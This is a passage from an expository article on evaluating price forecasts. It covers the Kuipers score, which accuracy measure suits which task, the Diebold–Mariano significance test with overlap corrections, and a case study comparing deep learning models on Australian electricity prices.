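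Granger and Pesaran's later paper also links the market-timing tests used in finance to the Kuipers score, a measure from weather forecasting. The Kuipers score is the share of rises that the forecaster predicted minus the share of falls that the forecaster wrongly called rises. It is 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4, for the skilled forecaster and 0 for anyone who always gives the same forecast. A positive score is the same as Henriksson and Merton's condition, $p_1+p_2>1$. If $K$ is the Kuipers score and $P_y$ the base rate, the gap between the actual and expected hit rates in the Pesaran–Timmermann test is

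$$\hat{P}-P_*=2P_y(1-P_y)K$$

### Matching measures to tasks

Few users can state their costs this exactly. The table lists suggested measures for four common tasks and the best forecaster for each in the five-day example.

| Task | Main measure | Supporting measure | Main measure unsuitable if | Best forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting a purchase | SMAPE | Mean error | Prices come close to zero or below it | A |
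| Trading with equal stakes | DS | Average profit per trade | Rises are much more or less common than falls | B |
| Limiting large losses | Theil's U | Largest errors | The price barely moves in the test period | C |
| Comparing many assets | Geometric mean of relative MAE | Share of assets on which the forecast beats no change | The no-change error is close to zero for some assets | A |

A buyer with a separate budget for each day should prefer A, whose forecasts were closest on four of the five days. But a buyer with one budget for the whole period should prefer C, whose total was closest. Buying one unit a day costs 520 in total, and C's forecasts add up to 517, B's to 513 and A's to 512.1. C's errors largely cancelled out, which the mean error shows. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a business may worry about consistently high or low forecasts even when each one is close.

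B is best for a trader who buys or sells one unit a day, because it was right every day and earned the most. If the base rate is far from 50 per cent, the trader should replace DS with the Kuipers score or the Pesaran–Timmermann test.

C suits someone who could not survive a large error, because it was never off by more than 3. If calculated only on the four calm days, Theil's U would have favoured A, so this user should also look at the largest errors directly. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) takes a similar approach using expected shortfall, a measure from financial risk analysis. It averages each method's SMAPE over the 10 per cent of series on which that method did worst. The paper compares 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. AutoETS, a form of exponential smoothing, came second on average SMAPE but did relatively poorly on its worst series. AutoLightGBM,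 which uses decision trees, had a poor average but came second on expected shortfall.

To compare A, B and C across many assets, the user can average each one's relative MAE. On this asset, A has the best relative MAE at 0.79, followed by C at 0.94 and B at 1.69, but five days of data on one asset don't show how they would do on others. If large errors are especially harmful, Theil's U is the better measure to average, and C has the best score on this asset.

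### When to use MASE or relative MAE

Relative MAE is better than SMAPE, DS or Theil's U when the cost of an error is proportional to its size in currency units and prices can fall to zero. An example is a factory that buys the same amount of electricity every hour. SMAPE exaggerates small errors in cheap hours, DS doesn't measure the size of errors, and Theil's U gives too much weight to price spikes.

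Diebold and Shin (2014), in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Divergence from Zero*, offer a more general argument for absolute errors. They compare the distribution of a forecaster's errors with that of a perfect forecaster, whose errors are all zero. On a graph showing, for each number, the share of errors at or below it, the perfect forecaster's line jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The area between that line and another forecaster's line equals the MAE. Diebold and Shin tried several variations on this approach, and all of them favoured absolute error or generalisations of it.

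MASE is more useful when the test period is short or unusually calm. If the price moves by only 0.01 a day during the test and a forecast is off by 0.05, the forecast's relative MAE and Theil's U are both 5, which makes it look very poor. If the average daily move in the training data was 2, its MASE is only 0.025, because the error is tiny compared with the asset's normal daily moves. The no-change forecast has an even lower MASE of 0.005, so the forecast still adds nothing.

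MASE is unsuitable if the market has changed since the training period. If daily moves have doubled in size, even the no-change forecast has a MASE of about 2. Hewamalage and colleagues similarly warn about scaling errors with training data when the series has changed abruptly.

### A procedure for comparing forecasts

1. Choose one main measure before seeing any results, and tell the forecasters what it is.
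2. Publish the exact formulas, including the version of SMAPE, the definition of the forecast change, the rule for ties and the benchmark in Theil's U.
3. Score the no-change forecast and an "always up" forecast on the same periods as the models. Use profit, the Kuipers score or another suitable measure if DS is misleading.
4. Report each horizon separately.
5. Test whether the difference between the leading forecasts could be due to chance.

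Leaving out the no-change forecast can mislead a line of research. Hewamalage and colleagues examined Autoformer, a neural network that its developers had tested on exchange rates without this comparison. At a horizon of 96 days, the published mean squared error was 0.197, and Hewamalage and colleagues got 0.149 when they ran the model themselves. The no-change forecast had an error of 0.078, so even the better Autoformer result implies a Theil's U of about 1.4. They list eight later papers that used the same data without the no-change forecast.

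Another model, FiLM, appeared to beat the no-change forecast at 720 days, with a published error of 0.727 against 0.817. Hewamalage and colleagues ran its code five times and got errors between 1.10 and 1.49.

An unexpectedly good Theil's U is a reason to check for data leakage. Hewamalage and colleagues showed this on a simulated random walk. When they split the whole series into smoother components before separating the training and test data, their model had an RMSE of 3.12, compared with 3.46 for a no-change forecast. When they prevented the leak, the model's RMSE rose to 5.65.

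Cerqueira and colleagues found that the best method depends on the forecast horizon. NHITS, a neural network, had the best average SMAPE over all horizons, but the simple methods AutoETS and AutoTheta were better one step ahead. A forecaster who needs only the next value would therefore choose the wrong method by relying on the overall average.

Reporting accuracy separately for calm and volatile periods can also help. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan studied forecasts of US share returns in excess of a riskless investment. Models using economic variables did significantly worse than a simple average in volatile periods, but may have done slightly better in calm ones.

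### The Diebold–Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano designed the test that Sitaula and Opitz used on squared errors. It also works with other measures of loss, such as the absolute error, or 1 for a wrong direction and 0 for a right one. For each period, subtract the second forecast's loss from the first's:

$$d_t=L_{1,t}-L_{2,t}$$

Then average the differences to get $\bar{d}$, and divide by the standard error of that average:

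$$DM=\frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{V/n}}$$

For one-step forecasts, $V$ is usually the variance of $d_t$. If the forecasts are equally accurate and there are many periods, $DM$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

In the five-day example, A's squared error minus C's is −8.96, −7.56, −9, −7.56 and 93.01. The average is 11.99 and its standard error is 18.12, so $DM$ is 0.66, with a p-value of about 0.51. With absolute errors, $DM$ is −0.27 and the p-value is 0.79. C leads on squared error and A on absolute error, but both leads could easily be due to chance. Five days are also too few for the normal approximation.

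Overlapping forecasts need a correction. A 24-hour forecast made at noon and another made at one o'clock have 23 hours in common, so a single piece of news can affect both errors. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, give a standard formula for forecasts $h$ steps ahead:

$$V=\gamma_0+\frac{2}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}(h-k)\,\gamma_k$$

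where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $\gamma_k$ is its covariance with the value $k$ periods earlier. Diebold and Lopez warn that even weak correlations can matter because they add up. If $h$ is 24 and the correlation is only 0.1 at each of the 23 lags, the standard error rises by 82 per cent. A $DM$ of 3 falls to 1.65, which is no longer significant.

The correction may still be too small when forecasts overlap heavily. If the correlation declines steadily from 1 to 0 over 24 hours, this formula captures only two-thirds of the true variance. Including more lags helps. Another option is to divide the forecasts into 24 sets that do not overlap and test each at one twenty-fourth of the usual significance level. Diebold and Lopez describe this approach for simpler tests and note that it is conservative, so it can miss real differences.

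The test can also be unreliable for nested models, where one model is a special case of the other. For example, a regression that predicts price changes becomes the no-change forecast if all its coefficients are zero. If price changes are unpredictable, the two forecasts become nearly identical as the training data grow. The average difference and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, and the normal approximation can fail.

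With limited training data, the larger model is also at a disadvantage. Suppose it predicts a change of $f$ when the actual change $u$ is unpredictable and averages zero. Its expected squared error is

$$E(u-f)^2=E(u^2)+E(f^2)$$

so it does worse than no change by the average of $f^2$, simply because its estimated coefficients are not exactly zero. A user deciding which forecast to buy should count that loss. A researcher who wants to know whether prices are predictable at all should allow for it. Clark and McCracken review two approaches to such tests, one based on work by West and the other on work by Giacomini and White, and use simulations to show when each is appropriate for nested models.

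Large improvements can fail the significance test if there are few observations. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues forecast New Zealand's economic growth with pretrained models. For goods-producing industries from 2020 to 2022, the largest version of the Moirai model had an RMSE of 5.08, against 14.52 for a forecast of no change in the growth rate. The error was 65 per cent lower, but the p-value was 0.069 because the period had only 12 quarters.

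The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasts at a time. Comparing every pair of nine models takes 36 tests, so Hewamalage and colleagues advise a correction for multiple tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, would require a p-value below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. Comparing eight models with one benchmark chosen in advance takes only eight tests, which raises the threshold to 0.05/8, or about 0.006.

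### Australian electricity prices

*Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility* (2026) shows what several measures can add to a comparison. It compares nine models trained on half-hourly prices from five Australian regions in 2023 and 2024 and tested on the first half of 2025. The models forecast every half-hour of the next 24 or 48 hours. These are the 24-hour results for six of the models, averaged over the five regions, with errors in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

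| Model | MAE | RMSE | Relative MAE | SMAPE (%) | DS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 69.9 | 433.4 | 0.735 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| CNN-LSTM | 70.0 | 432.4 | 0.738 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| Transformer | 70.3 | 430.6 | 0.739 | 66.3 | 59.8 |
| LSTM | 70.9 | 433.0 | 0.745 | 65.3 | 60.8 |
| TimeXer | 72.9 | 431.0 | 0.769 | 65.4 | 58.2 |
| DLinear | 82.1 | 432.6 | 0.870 | 70.6 | 54.1 |

Mamba is best on MAE and relative MAE, the Transformer on RMSE, and CNN-LSTM on SMAPE and DS. Across all nine models, the rankings by MAE, SMAPE and DS are similar, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. The RMSE ranking is quite different, and its correlations with the other three are between 0.35 and 0.45.

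Relative MAE ranks the models in the same order as MAE within each region, because it divides every model's error by the same number. It also shows whether a model is worth using, by comparing it with a benchmark that repeats the price from a week earlier. The best models had errors about a quarter lower than the benchmark's. In Queensland, however, the TimeMixer model scored 1.119, so the benchmark would have been more accurate. The printed formula leaves the first week of the test period out of the benchmark, so the model and benchmark errors do not cover exactly the same half-hours.

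RMSE mostly reflects price spikes. The study separately scored forecasts for the highest and lowest 5 per cent of prices, where CNN-LSTM had an MAE of 341 and an RMSE of 1,380. This tenth of the data accounts for about half of the model's total absolute error and almost all of its squared error. A single half-hour with an error of 15,000 dollars would make up about a sixth of a typical model's squared error in Queensland over the six months.

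TimeXer had the lowest MAE, RMSE and SMAPE on these extreme prices at 24 hours, although it was only fifth on overall MAE. This would interest a supplier worried about spikes. But scoring only extreme prices does not penalise false alarms. TimeMixer's RMSE on extreme prices was 1,385, almost the same as CNN-LSTM's, but its overall RMSE was higher, at 452 against 432. The extra error must have come mainly from half-hours with ordinary prices, perhaps because TimeMixer predicted spikes that never happened. A user who pays to prepare for spikes therefore needs both the extreme-price score and the overall score.

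SMAPE is a poor measure here because so many prices are negative. When prices were negative, CNN-LSTM's MAE was 69.3, slightly below its overall average, but its SMAPE was 178.7 per cent. The study treats the SMAPE formula as standard and doesn't give it, but scores this high rule out the version with a maximum of 100 per cent.

Directional symmetry (DS) measures how often a forecast gets the direction of price changes right, which the error scores do not. The study calculates it by comparing each forecast with the previous one, which is reasonable because all 48 come from the same origin. In Queensland, errors in dollars were largest between 16:00 and 20:30, when solar power fades and demand rises. DS often exceeded 70 per cent during much of that period because prices rose and fell more regularly. The forecasts could therefore be useful for deciding when to charge a battery, but much less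 useful for predicting what the power will cost. The study does not report the DS for a forecast that repeats last week's pattern, so it is unclear how much skill a score of 61.3 per cent represents.

The best model also depended on the horizon. At 48 hours, LSTM was best on MAE, relative MAE and DS, while TimeXer was best on RMSE and the Transformer on SMAPE. On every measure, the best model differed from the one at 24 hours. The study ran each experiment five times but did not test the differences for significance. Mamba's lead over CNN-LSTM on MAE was only 0.2 per cent, which is too small to justify choosing Mamba without such a test.

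### Does using several measures help?

Reporting several measures lets researchers emphasise whichever one favours their model. If two forecasters were equally good and five measures were independent, each forecaster would have a 97 per cent chance of winning on at least one. Real measures overlap, so the chance is lower, but the problem is still serious. In the Australian results, five of the nine models had the best average on at least one measure at one of the two horizons.

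Hewamalage and colleagues also report the objection that scoring the same forecasts on many measures is inappropriate, because a different forecast value scores best on each. They reply that some users need forecasts that do reasonably well on all the measures, and that extra measures are a useful check. Naming the main measure in advance keeps this benefit and makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards.

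Sometimes users know the general form of their loss function but not its exact parameters. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, Barendse and Patton (2020) developed tests that compare forecasts over a range of loss functions, such as those of investors with different attitudes to risk. Researchers then don't have to base their conclusion on one convenient parameter value.

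Others argue that the choice of measure hardly matters. Hewamalage and colleagues report that *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) found that many different measures agree on the best methods in large samples, if those methods are consistently better. It also found that fitting a model with one measure and scoring it with another made little difference. Cerqueira and colleagues cite this agreement and use only SMAPE for their comparison.

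This is reassuring when one method clearly dominates, but one rarely does for short-horizon prices. The measures disagreed about the best model even though the Australian test data contained more than 43,000 half-hourly prices. A few spikes largely determined the squared-error result, so the effective sample for that measure was much smaller.

More data also cannot settle a disagreement that arises because the measures reward different forecasts. In the example of a likely small fall and a possible large rise, a forecast of 98 scores better on SMAPE and a forecast of 101.6 scores better on Theil's U, and a longer test would only make both results clearer.
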